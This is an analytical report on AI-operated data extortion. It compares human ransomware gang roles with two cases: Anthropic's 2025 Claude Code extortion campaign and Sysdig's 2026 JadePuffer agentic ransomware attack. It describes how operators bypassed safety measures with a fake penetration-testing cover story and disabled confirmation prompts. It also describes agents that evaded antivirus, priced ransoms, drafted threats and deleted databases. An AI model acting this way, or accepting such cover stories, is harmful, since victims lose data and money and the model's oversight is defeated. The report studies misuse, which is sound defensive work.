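# AI-run data extortion operations and the human roles that remain in them

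## How data extortion works and who does what in a human gang

Data extortion is a crime in which attackers steal an organization's data and demand payment not to publish or sell it. Many attackers also use ransomware, software that encrypts the victim's data, and demand payment for the key to unlock it. Others rely only on the threat of exposure. Most large groups run a leak site, a website where they name victims and publish stolen data, and these sites provide a rough count of victims. Groups listed 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total on record, according to figures from the security firm Check Point reported in Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026).

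In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and security companies began to describe criminals who handed much of this work to a coding agent, which is a language model with tools that writes and runs commands, reads the results and continues towards a goal. *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes one such campaign against at least 17 organizations. People still set up the agents and expected to collect the money. This raises the question of who runs an operation when an agent does the hacking but a person picks the victim and takes the money.

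In all-human gangs, the person who breaks into a network is often not the one who picks the victim or bargains over the ransom. The way these gangs divide the work is a useful baseline for judging what changes when an AI agent joins.

### The functions of an extortion operation

The work falls into nine functions, in roughly this order:

1. Preparing infrastructure: setting up servers, malware, anonymous contact channels and a leak site.
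2. Choosing victims: deciding which organizations to attack and which to leave alone.
3. Initial access: gaining the first foothold in a victim's network, such as a stolen login or an unpatched server.
4. Lateral movement and credential theft: spreading from the first compromised machine to others in the same network, and collecting passwords and administrator rights along the way.
5. Data triage: sorting the stolen files to find what is most valuable or most damaging to the victim.
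6. Setting the price: deciding how much to ask, usually from what the files reveal about the victim's finances.
7. Writing the demand: telling the victim what the attackers hold, what they want and by when.
8. Negotiating: answering the victim's questions, proving possession of the data and haggling over the sum.
9. Collecting and laundering payment: receiving the cryptocurrency, dividing it and hiding its origin so that the members can spend it.

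Groups that use ransomware also encrypt files, normally after they have copied the data out. The order of the steps varies. Many gangs choose a victim only once they have access to it, and files from one victim sometimes help them get into another.

### How a gang divides the work

NDTV's *Meet 'The Gentlemen'* describes the large ransomware groups as operating much like franchises. A core team develops the ransomware, maintains the servers, hosts the leak site and negotiates. Affiliates use the group's tools to break into networks, steal data and deploy the ransomware, and they share the proceeds with the group. Other specialists sell to both the core team and the affiliates. Access brokers sell access to networks they have already broken into, and launderers move the ransom through chains of wallets and exchanges until it is hard to trace.

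A leak in May 2026 exposed the internal workings of one such group, The Gentlemen, which emerged in mid-2025 and has since competed with Qilin to be the most active ransomware gang. Someone stole an internal database and offered it for sale for $10,000. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) analyzes the part of the members' chats that the firm obtained, about 44 megabytes of what may be a 16-gigabyte set.

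Those chats involve nine accounts. The administrator, zeta88, builds the ransomware and the control panel that affiliates use, and runs the servers. He also selects targets, assigns them to teams of two or three, and manages negotiations and payouts. Another member, qbit, scans for poorly protected internet-facing devices, explores the networks behind them and recruits suppliers of access. A third, quant, works from leaked logins and maintains a powerful machine for guessing passwords. A broker called Mamba supplies access to corporate remote-login systems. When several members work on the same intrusion, they split the affiliates' share.

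These jobs overlap. Of the 29 attack campaigns that Check Point Research could tie to a contact address, four used the administrator's own, and the chats show him encrypting a victim's systems himself. He also built the administration panel in three days with AI coding assistants, according to Check Point's shorter account of the leak. Affiliates can also take over the core team's work. Muncaster reported in October 2026, in *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds*, that an affiliate of The Gentlemen had run a parallel leak site while extorting about two dozen victims.

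Two episodes from the leak show how the later functions work. In one negotiation, the group opened at $250,000 and settled for $190,000. In another case, the group stole data from a British software consultancy and used it to attack a company in Turkey. The group then offered the Turkish company proof that the intrusion had come through the consultancy and encouraged it to consider legal action. Someone had to recognize how the stolen files could be used and then use them to pressure a second victim, which takes more than sorting documents by sensitivity.

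The administrator of The Gentlemen keeps 10 percent of every ransom and the affiliates get the other 90, according to Krebs on Security's *Who Runs the Ransomware Group ‘The Gentlemen?’* (2026). Affiliates usually get 70 to 80 percent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026). Most of the income therefore goes to the people who do the intrusions, while the administrator, who picks targets and handles negotiations, takes a small cut of many ransoms. The split partly reflects competition for skilled affiliates, so it is a poor measure of who is in charge. It does suggest what an agent might be worth to a criminal, who could keep the affiliates' 90 percent by replacing them with software.

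Extortion also does not require a gang. *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), a report from Coveware by Veeam, a firm that helps victims respond to attacks, attributes 17 percent of the firm's cases in the second quarter of 2026 to "lone wolf" attackers, a category that covers single people and small groups. The share was 13 percent in the previous quarter. The report does not tie the rise to AI, and these attackers may be former affiliates who know the trade well. Still, one person performing or buying all nine functions was already a familiar arrangement before AI agents came into use.

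### How gangs choose their victims

Research by the security company Sophos suggests that choosing the victim is often a minor decision. In *Eeny, meeny, miny, moe?*, its Counter Threat Unit argues that most financially motivated ransomware attacks are opportunistic. The attackers collect whatever access they can get, through phishing, stolen passwords or unpatched systems, and make any selection afterwards. The researchers therefore speak of "victimization" rather than "targeting".

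On this account, attackers choose victims mostly by ruling some out. Many Russian and Eastern European groups avoid organizations in Russia and allied countries so as not to provoke the local police. Some exclude hospitals. Some require affiliates to pick companies above a certain revenue, so that the ransom justifies the time. Inexperienced affiliates may rule out no one and learn whom they have attacked only after stealing the data and deploying the ransomware. Sophos gives the example of the Qilin affiliate who attacked Synnovis in June 2024 and badly disrupted National Health Service operations in London. The researchers think it very unlikely that the affiliate foresaw the disruption.

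Victim selection happens even later in mass thefts. The group Clop (also written Cl0p) has repeatedly exploited flaws in file-transfer software to take data automatically from every customer it could reach. It needed the files before it could work out who its victims were and which ones to press hardest.

Some groups choose their victims deliberately. Scattered Spider, a loose collective of mostly young English speakers, picks well-known companies partly for prestige and then talks its way in by phoning their help desks. State-backed groups usually choose deliberately too. The Gentlemen's administrator assigns targets to teams, but he may well be choosing from networks already within reach, because his group relies heavily on scanning and bought access. Check Point attributes most victim selection to accessibility and opportunity, according to Help Net Security's summary of its analysis of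 the third quarter of 2026.

"A person picked the victim" can therefore describe very different amounts of human direction. The person may have named a company in advance and had it attacked by whatever route would work, or may have removed a few names from a list that a scanner produced.

### How often victims pay

Most victims now refuse to pay. In the second quarter of 2026, 19 percent of victims in Coveware by Veeam's cases paid, down from 36 percent two years earlier and the lowest rate the company has recorded. When attackers stole data without encrypting any, 15 percent of victims paid, also a record low. The corresponding figures for the third quarter of 2025 were 23 and 19 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* (2025). For the third quarter of 2026, Coveware gives the overall figure as "fewer than one in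 four".

Theft alone used to work better. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25 percent of victims paid in Clop's first mass-theft campaign, which hit more than 100 organizations and probably earned the group tens of millions of dollars. Victims then had little idea what the attackers had taken, and many saw payment as the practical option.

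The main reason for the decline is that a victim of pure theft cannot check that the stolen files have been deleted, whereas a victim of encryption can see whether a decryption key works. When police took down the LockBit group in February 2024, they found data that the group had promised to delete after victims paid. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes the case of Klue, a market-intelligence company that lost its customers' data to a group called Icarus in June 2026. Someone reportedly paid for deletion, and it then emerged that a second criminal group held samples of the same data.

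Other sources give quite different rates, mostly because they count different victims:

- The insurer Coalition found that 14 percent of its policyholders hit by ransomware in 2025 paid, according to Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026). Professional negotiators working for those victims cut the opening demand by 65 percent on average.
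- The blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that 28 percent of victims paid in 2025, for a total of about $820 million, as reported in TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. Its figure for 2024 was 62.8 percent, so far above Coveware's for the same year that the two firms can hardly be measuring the same thing.
- In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48 percent of the organizations whose data attackers had encrypted paid. Among large enterprises the share was just over half, with a median payment of $1.54 million, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (2026).

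Coveware's 15 percent is the most relevant of these numbers for data extortion without encryption, although the firm cautions that its cases are not a representative sample of the market. If its clients are typical, an attacker who steals data from twenty organizations can expect about three to pay.

Those payments averaged $1.88 million in the second quarter of 2026, but the median was $150,000. Coveware attributes the gap largely to a few very large payments to Silent Ransom, a group that steals confidential files from law firms. Its members phone employees while posing as technical support, and some have walked into law offices and talked staff into giving them a workstation. Criminals can evidently make money either by attacking many organizations with little effort on each or by working hard on a few with unusually sensitive files. Coding agents more obviously fit the first approach.

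### Coding agents and three kinds of AI attack

Software developers use coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code for ordinary work. Claude Code runs in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. The user states a goal in plain language. The model writes a command, and a surrounding program runs it and returns the output as text. The model uses that output to write the next command, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task complete or a person stops it. The cycle is not specific to programming, so a model that can fix a script after an error message can also try another route after a failed login.

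In an attack, the operator is the person who sets up and instructs the agent. (Writers on ransomware often use "operator" for the core team of a gang; here that team's head is the administrator.) Many agents accept an instruction file, which they read in each session, so the operator need not repeat every instruction. The file gives the operator's aims and preferred methods.

"AI attack" is a loose term, since criminals can also use a language model without giving it access to a victim's network. Baciu (2026), in *3AM Hits European Schools*, a report for the security company Bitdefender, distinguishes three kinds. In an AI-generated attack, a model writes the malware, often in bulk. In an AI-assisted attack, human engineers build the tools and use AI to work faster. In an AI-operated attack, the AI carries out the intrusion itself, choosing and writing commands, reading the results and adjusting.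 The first two labels describe how the attackers made their tools, and only the third describes who or what carries out the attack. Real cases can combine these kinds. Baciu classes his report's main case, an intrusion into British schools by an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group, as a hybrid of human and agent work.

Criminals can rely heavily on AI without using it to run an intrusion. One example is a seller in the United Kingdom whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-5004. The seller, active on criminal forums since at least January 2025, used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it in packages. The basic program cost $400, a fuller kit with a management console $800, and a tool for disguising malware from security software $1,200. Anthropic concluded that, without Claude, the seller apparently could not have written the encryption or evasion features or fixed faults in them.

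In Bitdefender's terms, this is AI-generated malware. The model helped with the first of the nine functions, preparing infrastructure. Any buyer would still have to find a victim, get in, steal the data and persuade someone to pay. Anthropic described the product and the sales listings in detail but no attack by a buyer, so the case is evidence about who can now make ransomware but little evidence about who can run an extortion operation.

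Baciu defines an AI-operated attack by the intrusion alone, which corresponds to initial access, lateral movement and perhaps some data triage. An attack can therefore meet the definition even if a person chooses the victim, sets the price, negotiates and collects the money. A remaining human role is any function that a person still performs after the agent has taken over the rest.

There are two ways to gauge how much such roles matter, and they can lead to opposite conclusions. One is the action share, the fraction of an operation's steps that the AI performed. The other is to look for decision points, where a person must choose or approve the next step before the operation continues. An agent may run hundreds of commands and have an action share close to 100 percent, yet stop once to ask the operator whether to send the demand. The operator can then prevent the extortion by refusing.

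## The 2025 Claude Code campaign against 17 organizations

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to break into organizations, copy their data and threaten to publish it. The company tracks this operator as GTG-2002, short for "Generative Threat Group", its label for people and groups who abuse AI. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organizations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The operator did not encrypt the victims' systems, so paying would get them only a promise not to expose the data.

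Anthropic called the method "vibe hacking". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) later described how the operator gives the agent a general goal, such as using a stolen login, and lets the agent work out how to achieve it. Very often the operator does not understand the victim's systems in any detail.

Some basic facts about the campaign are uncertain. Anthropic's full August report says it "potentially" affected 17 organizations, while a shorter web summary, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), says the operator "targeted" them. Neither gives the number of organizations that lost data or received a demand. Anthropic wrote in August of activity in "the last month", and The Hacker News (2025) dated the thefts to July. But Anthropic's November report on a different case, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), dated the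 discovery of the extortion campaign to June.

Anthropic's figures for the size of the demands are also inconsistent. Its description of the ransom notes gives a range of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, which The Japan Times (2025) repeated. But according to the report's key findings and the web summary, some demands exceeded $500,000. The range may cover only the notes on victims' computers, with larger demands sent some other way, or one of the figures may be a mistake. Either way, the sums were ordinary for this kind of crime. The Gentlemen, for example, opened one negotiation at $250,000.

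### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic, which supplied the model, investigated the campaign. It acknowledged in its November report that it can see only how people use Claude, and the same limit must apply to GTG-2002. Its investigators could study the operator's requests and the agent's actions, but not the operator's email, cryptocurrency wallets, other software or conversations with partners, except where some of this passed through Claude. Work that a person did elsewhere would not appear in the sessions, so the agent's share of the crime may look larger than it was.

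The August report also includes four documents: a summary of a Claude Code session, the instruction file, an analysis written after a break-in and a ransom note. Anthropic labels all four as simulated, and descriptions in square brackets replace most of the specifics. In the web summary, Anthropic explains that its threat intelligence team created the ransom note for demonstration after analyzing files from the real operation, though the note's caption could give the impression that Claude wrote that text for a victim.

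These exhibits presumably resemble the originals, since they would be of little use otherwise. But they are weaker evidence than Anthropic's direct statements about the case, and they cannot establish what the operator typed on a particular day or what the agent wrote to a particular victim.

### The five phases of the campaign

The operator ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools, and gave it an instruction file. Anthropic divides what followed into five phases.

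The campaign began with reconnaissance. The agent scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways employees use to reach their employer's network from outside, and identified vulnerable ones. Anthropic mentions "high success rates" but gives no figures. The agent also wrote programs that collected information about internet-facing systems and sorted it by country and type of technology. The operator set the overall aim and provided criteria for ranking targets in the instruction file.

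Anthropic describes the targeting as opportunistic, which is also how most human gangs choose victims. A scan of thousands of gateways can turn up far more than 17 candidates, and Anthropic does not explain what narrowed the list. It could have been the ranking criteria, the agent's judgment, the operator's choice or which break-ins succeeded.

The second phase covers initial access and credential theft. The agent mapped networks, located the most important machines, such as database servers and the domain controllers that manage user accounts, and extracted several sets of credentials. Anthropic describes the agent's role as "direct operational support", including guidance on lateral movement and gaining higher privileges. The word "guidance" suggests that a person at the keyboard was taking advice, but elsewhere Anthropic credits Claude with "on-keyboard" operations. Claude may have advised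 a person at some times and operated directly at others.

It is also unclear who obtained initial access. In November, Anthropic wrote that the operator began intrusions with compromised VPNs. The simulated session summary includes a request to break in "using supplied access details", which would mean the operator had given the agent a way in, perhaps one bought from a broker. But the agent had also been scanning for vulnerable VPNs and may have found some entry points itself. Anthropic does not break down the 17 cases by how they started, so either the operator or the agent could have obtained most of the initial access.

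In the third phase, the agent worked on malware. It altered an existing tunneling tool, which carries an attacker's traffic in and out of a network, so that Windows' built-in antivirus software would not recognize it. It also wrote another program from scratch for a similar purpose. When early versions were detected, the agent supplied other evasion techniques. The operator asked for malicious programs that looked like legitimate Microsoft tools.

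Anthropic does not say whether the agent detected these failures itself or the operator reported them. The simulated analysis lists repairing attack tools among the operator's specific requests, so a person may have stepped in when something broke. An agent that detects and fixes its own failures needs much less supervision than one that waits for a person to report them.

In the fourth phase, the agent stole and sorted data from organizations including a defense contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution. The stolen data included Social Security numbers, bank details, patient records and technical documents covered by US arms-export rules. The agent extracted thousands of individual records and organized them by how they could be used to make money. According to Anthropic, Claude decided which data to take. The operator has a somewhat larger role in the simulated analysis,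 asking for financial systems and citizens' records by category and leaving the agent to find them.

In the final phase, the agent used the stolen files to prepare the extortion. It studied victims' finances to decide how much to demand and wrote a separate ransom note for each victim. The notes quoted exact financial figures and employee counts, and included threats based on the regulations in the victim's industry. They appeared on victims' computers at startup. Anthropic does not describe what the operator supplied at this stage. Somebody needed a way to receive Bitcoin and read incoming email, but none of the five phases covers negotiation or payment.

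### The instruction file

Software developers use Claude Code's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, to record things like how they want code formatted. According to Anthropic, GTG-2002's file contained a cover story, detailed attack methods and a framework for prioritizing targets.

As a cover story, the operator claimed to be testing network security under official support contracts. Professional testers break into networks with the owner's permission and use many of the same commands as criminals, so an agent would struggle to tell the two apart from the commands alone. A human gang doesn't need such a cover story, because its affiliates already know that the job is a crime.

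The pretense of security testing fits the later phases badly, because a legitimate tester does not price a client's stolen records or threaten to send them to the press. Even the simulated documents mix testing with extortion. One describes a "security assessment" of a government financial institution and gives extortion as the assessment's ultimate goal. Anthropic does not explain how the operator moved from supposed testing to extortion. The only detail in the session summary about this is that the operator had bypassed safety measures.

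Most of the simulated file describes methods, with sections on connecting to a victim's VPN, listing user accounts, collecting credentials and exploring a network after the first login, plus a seven-step checklist for each new network. The agent must try guessing passwords once it has found the accounts, and is told to keep logs. The file ends with reminders to stay hidden and create few files. It also contains an instruction to reply in Russian, which suggests a Russian-speaking operator, although Anthropic does not attribute the campaign to any country.

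If the original file was similar, the operator either knew the trade or had borrowed from someone who did. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, also seems to have had a skilled operator in mind. In an interview with The Verge, quoted in OODA Loop's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, he said a "sophisticated actor" could now do alone what might once have taken a team of such actors. On this view, the agent mainly saved labor. GTG-2002 is therefore weaker evidence than the ransomware seller GTG-5004 that a beginner could run such a campaign. However, a novice could have copied the methods from public guides or asked Claude to write the file.

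The target-ranking framework would be the most useful part for judging who chose the victims, but the simulated file has no section on it. Anthropic refers to a "structured approach to victim targeting", which suggests that the framework ranked organizations. It may also have ranked machines inside a network, since the simulated session summary includes an instruction to find high-value targets within internal systems. Anthropic does not give the criteria, which could have been revenue, sector, country or ease of entry. A rule that favored rich organizations would resemble the revenue thresholds that some ransomware groups set for their affiliates. With such a rule, the operator would have chosen the kind of victim, but not necessarily any victim by name.

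### Anthropic's claims about who made the decisions

Anthropic plays down the instruction file as "simply a preferential guide". It says Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to penetrate a network, which data to take and how to make the demands psychologically effective.

This is partly right. An agent cannot learn from a general checklist which of several hundred servers holds the payroll, or which of a hospital's files would most worry its managers. The agent had to work these things out in each network, as an experienced affiliate would have done in a human gang. But "simply a preferential guide" is an odd description of a file that, in Anthropic's words, provided "detailed attack methodologies", and the simulated version makes one step mandatory. The operator had evidently made many decisions before each session began. The action share would not reflect those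 decisions, because the agent carried out the resulting steps. They would not create decision points either, because the agent did not have to stop and ask.

Anthropic never defines "tactical" or "strategic". In the web summary, it wrote that Claude "was allowed to" make these decisions, which implies that the operator had delegated them and could have taken them back. In the full report's conclusions, Anthropic extends the claim to decisions about "targeting, exploitation, and monetization". It gives examples of the last two but none of Claude selecting an organization to attack. The closest example is a list of abandoned commercial targets in the simulated analysis, but it appears under the heading for the user's requests and intent, so the operator may well have dropped those targets.

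Klein went further in the Verge interview, describing Claude as "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop. Three months later, Anthropic compared the extortion campaign with the espionage case it had since uncovered and wrote that in the extortion campaign "humans remained very much in the loop directing operations".

The two statements are compatible if Klein was describing who carried out the steps and the November report described who directed them, but they give quite different pictures of the same crime. Klein was explaining why the August case was new, while the November report used that case as a contrast to show that the espionage case was even more autonomous. Neither described a specific moment when a person stepped in or stayed out.

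"End-to-end" is also accurate only in a narrow sense. Anthropic documents the agent's work from the first scans to the ransom note, but nothing published shows that Claude had a role in collecting payment.

The simulated session summary gives some idea of how the operator might have directed the work. In it, the operator had disabled confirmations, presumably the prompts with which Claude Code asks a user to approve an action. The operator also wanted immediate execution "without hesitation" and a move to the next victim once the current one was finished. With settings like these, the agent would rarely stop for the operator to make a decision. The operator could still watch, interrupt and redirect it, and according to the November account, that is roughly what happened.

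### What the agent recommended and what the operator used

Besides writing the notes, the agent drew up what Anthropic calls "profit plans", which set out several ways to make money from each victim. The simulated example concerns an organization with donors and an endowment. It offers four options:

1. Demand money from the organization, with threats to reveal salaries, sell donor data and report it to regulators.
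2. Sell the data to other criminals.
3. Extort major donors individually by threatening to disclose their donations.
4. Combine these, starting with the organization and keeping the data sale as a fallback.

The plan includes estimates of the revenue from these options and the chance that the direct demand succeeds. It recommends starting with the organization and trying the other options later. In a human gang, an administrator or an experienced negotiator might give this kind of advice.

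However, a plan in a Claude session does not show that the operator carried it out. The operator is known to have used some of what the agent produced, but there is no evidence about whether they used the rest.

| Element | What the agent produced | What Anthropic reports about its use |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Amounts based on victims' financial records | Notes demanded $75,000 to $500,000, with no comparison between recommended and final amounts |
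| Ransom note | Notes with figures and threats specific to each victim | Notes appeared on victims' machines, but the number of victims is unknown |
| Deadline | 48 to 72 hours, with increasing penalties | The terms were in the notes, with no word on whether the operator enforced them |
| Contact details | A separate email address for each victim | The addresses were in the notes, with no word on who read the replies |
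| Profit plan | Direct extortion, data sales and demands to individuals | The operator attempted direct extortion, with no word on the other options |

Anthropic describes the agent as "calculating optimal ransom amounts" but offers no evidence that the amounts were optimal or even sensible, which would require knowing how victims responded. It also does not say whether the operator used the agent's figures unchanged. If so, the agent in effect set the ransoms, but if the operator revised the figures, the agent was closer to an analyst advising the person who made the final decision.

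The ransom notes are the clearest case of the operator adopting the agent's work. Anthropic states that victims' machines displayed them, so the operator either sent them or let the agent send them. Anthropic does not say which, or whether the operator read each note first. Reading a note before it was sent would probably have been the last easy opportunity to call off the extortion of that victim.

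### What remains unknown

Anthropic's account stops at about the point where the victims would have learned of the theft. It also omits some basic facts about how the operator worked:

- Nobody has said who answered victims' emails. The operator, a partner or an AI model could have done it. The simulated ransom note calls the demand non-negotiable but offers sample files as proof, so it at least anticipates a reply.
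- Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid. At Coveware's 19 percent rate for pure data theft in the third quarter of 2025, about three of the 17 would have paid, assuming that all of them received a demand.
- The route of any money is unknown. The notes asked for Bitcoin and the simulated profit plan mentions a wallet, but Anthropic does not mention laundering.
- There is no count of the operator's interventions. Anthropic published no number of prompts, commands or hours for GTG-2002, although it later estimated the human share of the work in the espionage case.
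- The number of people involved is uncertain. Anthropic wrote of "a cybercriminal" and "a single operator" in August, but of "humans" in November. The Verge's article called the group a "ring".
- Apart from the failed attempts to evade antivirus software, Anthropic describes no mistakes by the agent. In the espionage case Claude sometimes reported stolen credentials that did not work, and the attackers had to check its results. If the same thing happened here, checking was another job for the operator.

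Anthropic described Claude's part in the extortion in detail, including the deadlines, but said nothing about negotiation or payment. The company had good reason to report it if Claude had also bargained with victims or moved the proceeds, so its silence is some evidence that Claude did neither. The most likely explanation is that negotiation and payment happened outside Claude or did not happen at all. The operator may have handled them alone, as many lone extortionists do, or brought in someone else.

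The missing information on how often the operator intervened differs from the other gaps because Anthropic could probably have supplied it. The sessions would show each time the operator typed a new instruction, and a count per victim would have done much to reconcile Klein's description with the November one.

### Later disclosures

Anthropic banned the accounts, began building an automated classifier to detect similar activity, and shared technical details of the attack with partners and authorities. Banning the accounts could not recover the stolen data, and the operator could have kept pressing victims by email without AI. No arrests, confirmed payments or victims' names appear to have become public since.

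Anthropic's 2026 publications add context but no new facts about the case. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The period includes the GTG-2002 campaign, but the data are anonymous, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the campaign's accounts are included. The most common techniques were malware development, in 67 percent of accounts, and disguising files or code, in about 65 percent. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used a model for lateral movement (moving between systems inside a network), and these had higher risk scores on average than the rest. GTG-2002's use of Claude inside victims' networks was therefore unusual even among banned accounts.

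Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cyber operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and does not discuss GTG-2002. Some of these newer operations ran for hours or days with little human input, but Anthropic found that people were "still heavily involved in target selection, monetization of findings, and review of results". If people still did this work in 2026, when agents were more capable, the operator of GTG-2002 probably did at least some of it in 2025.

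## JadePuffer: a database attack run by an agent in 2026

On July 1, 2026, the cloud-security company Sysdig reported that an AI agent had broken into one server, encrypted records on another, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note. Michael Clark, the company's director of threat research, described the case as the first documented example of "agentic ransomware". *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an extortion operation "driven end-to-end" by a language model, much as Klein had described the Claude Code campaign the year before.

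Unlike Anthropic in the GTG-2002 case, Sysdig had no access to the operator's instructions to the agent. It captured the code that the attacker ran, often with timestamps, so its account is precise about the intrusion but contains almost nothing about the person behind it. Clark uses "JadePuffer" sometimes for the agent and sometimes for whoever set it up, which makes a few of his sentences hard to interpret.

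### The attack

The attack took place in late June, according to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. The agent got in through a server running Langflow, a popular tool for building AI applications. A flaw in Langflow let anyone run code on the server without logging in. According to The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*, Langflow's developers had released a fix in April 2025, so the server had been unpatched for more than a year.

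The agent first searched the server for keys to AI services, cloud logins, cryptocurrency wallets and database passwords. It copied Langflow's own database, read the copy and deleted it. Then it scanned the internal network, opened a file store that still had its default password, and picked out files whose names suggested they held credentials. It also set the server to contact the attacker's machine every 30 minutes.

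The real target was a separate production server, also exposed to the internet. It ran a MySQL database and Nacos, an Alibaba product that stores the settings programs use to find and connect to each other. The agent logged in to the database as its most powerful user, with a password that Sysdig had not seen it steal. It attacked Nacos in several ways at once and gave itself an administrator account. It also spent about eight minutes testing whether it could break out of the database into the underlying machine, but Sysdig reports no sign that it succeeded.

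The agent then encrypted all 1,342 configuration records in Nacos with a function built into MySQL, and deleted the originals and their history. It put a ransom note, a Bitcoin address and an email address in a new database table. Two minutes later, it updated the note with the exact number of records. After that it began deleting entire databases, including some whose names suggest customer and user records.

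Why the agent needed the Langflow server is unclear. The target was reachable from the internet and the agent had a working password, so it could probably have attacked the database directly. Going through another machine helps hide where an attack comes from. Clark does not say whether the two servers belonged to the same organization.

The Langflow server may have been a decoy, set up to attract attackers and record what they do. Clark mentions text "planted" in the environment and a stolen file saved "inside the jail", a term for a closed-off part of a computer. Sysdig does not call the server a decoy, but a decoy would explain how the company captured so much of the attacker's code. It would also mean that only the database server belonged to a real victim.

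### Evidence that a model was driving

Clark's case relies partly on comments in the attacker's code. The attacker sent more than 600 payloads, or code to run on the servers, and many contained plain English comments explaining the purpose of each step. Some comments ranked databases by return on investment, and one noted which database was the largest. Language models add comments by default, but people rarely do so in code they will run once and throw away.

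The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that it ran the attack, because a person could have asked a chatbot for the script and run it themselves. In Bitdefender's terms, that would be an AI-assisted attack rather than an AI-operated one.

The way the attacker handled errors is more telling. Clark gives exact times for one sequence, in which the agent was trying to create its administrator account on Nacos:

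1. At 19:34:24, it created the account.
2. At 19:34:36, it tried to log in and failed.
3. At 19:34:48, it tried the product's default login and also prepared a simpler password, which covered two possible causes of the failure.
4. At 19:35:07, it deleted the account and rebuilt it, using a different method to convert the password into the scrambled form that Nacos stores.
5. At 19:35:18, it logged in successfully.

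The login probably failed because the original method had produced nothing, leaving the account's scrambled password blank. The agent sent a 15-line fix 31 seconds after the failed login. Clark argues that a person would have needed much longer to read the result, work out the cause and write the correction.

Other repairs were just as specific. When the file store returned data in a different format from the one requested, the next payload read the format it had returned. When MySQL blocked the deletion of a database because other records depended on it, the agent turned off that check, deleted the database and turned the check back on. An ordinary script would have repeated the failed step or stopped, unless its author had foreseen each of these problems.

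Clark also reports that the agent read some of the planted text and responded in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. This happened again in sessions weeks apart. The response is evidence against an automated scanner, which would have ignored the text, but a person could have understood it too. Clark does not reveal the text or the response, perhaps to keep the method useful, so outsiders cannot judge how strong this evidence is.

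An agent probably did the technical work. The repairs came too quickly for a person to have written them and were too specific for a fixed script. A person may still have been watching, since an operator who was happy with the agent's progress would have had no reason to interrupt.

Neither of Sysdig's two reports on JadePuffer names the model. CyberScoop reports that the researchers found evidence of several models, but adds only that the agent accessed keys for four AI providers on the victim's systems. Stealing a provider's key does not show that the provider's model ran the attack.

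All of this evidence comes from one company, Sysdig, which sells products designed to detect such attacks. When The Decoder covered the report, no victim, police force or other security firm had confirmed it, and none appears to have done so since. A longer analysis from August, ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, relies on Sysdig for the facts of the attack. Sysdig published much of the code and the timings, so other specialists can check its reasoning, but not whether the victim existed or what the attack cost it.

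### What the person did

In his original report, Clark concluded that the evidence pointed to an autonomous agent "rather than a human operator". A few days later, in a CyberScoop interview published on July 6, he added that a person had "set up and pointed the operation", chosen a victim and provided the servers, including one for controlling the attack and one for receiving stolen data (Kapko, 2026).

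The clarification seems to have first appeared in the CyberScoop interview, which TechCrunch credits in a story partly reprinted in HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*. According to TechCrunch, the clarification doesn't contradict Sysdig's original claim. That is true if the claim covers only the technical work. But a person had prepared the infrastructure and chosen the victim, the first two of the nine functions in an extortion operation, so "end-to-end" can at most mean from the break-in onwards.

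On July 17, after the clarification, Insurance Journal's opinion piece *Viewpoint* (2026) still described an attack that ran "without a single human directing it".

Whether a person also supplied the database password is less certain than most of the coverage suggests. Clark wrote in the original report that Sysdig did not know where the password came from and had not seen the agent take it from the victim's environment. A later copy of the report, which links to the July 20 follow-up, still contains that statement.

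CyberScoop wrote that the password had not come from the victim's environment, "indicating" that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in. The wording is CyberScoop's rather than Clark's, and it reads as an inference. TechCrunch then stated as fact, citing Clark, that someone had obtained the credentials separately and given them to the operation. ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* also reported Clark as saying that a person had found the initial credentials. In August, ZeroFox still described the credentials as "of unknown provenance".

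Clark may have told reporters more than they quoted, and a person is the most obvious source of the password. The operator could have stolen it, bought it from a broker or found it in a leak. But Sysdig did not see the theft, and the agent could also have collected the password from another system that Sysdig was not monitoring.

Whether the operator supplied the password matters because it gave access to the database, the real target. If the operator did, the agent gained initial access only to the Langflow server, and a person had already arranged entry to the database. The agent's most impressive repair, which took 31 seconds, came after the database login.

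It is also unclear how much work the operator put into choosing the victim. ZeroFox infers from the move to the second server that the attacker probably knew something about the target in advance. The operator might have researched the company, or might just have had a working password and given it to the agent. The latter would resemble the way many human gangs choose victims, starting from whatever access they have.

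It is also unclear who decided what to do with the database. Clark acknowledges that Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions. The operator may have ordered it to encrypt the configuration records and delete the databases, or may have asked it to make money and let it choose how. The comments about return on investment suggest that the agent at least decided which databases to delete first.

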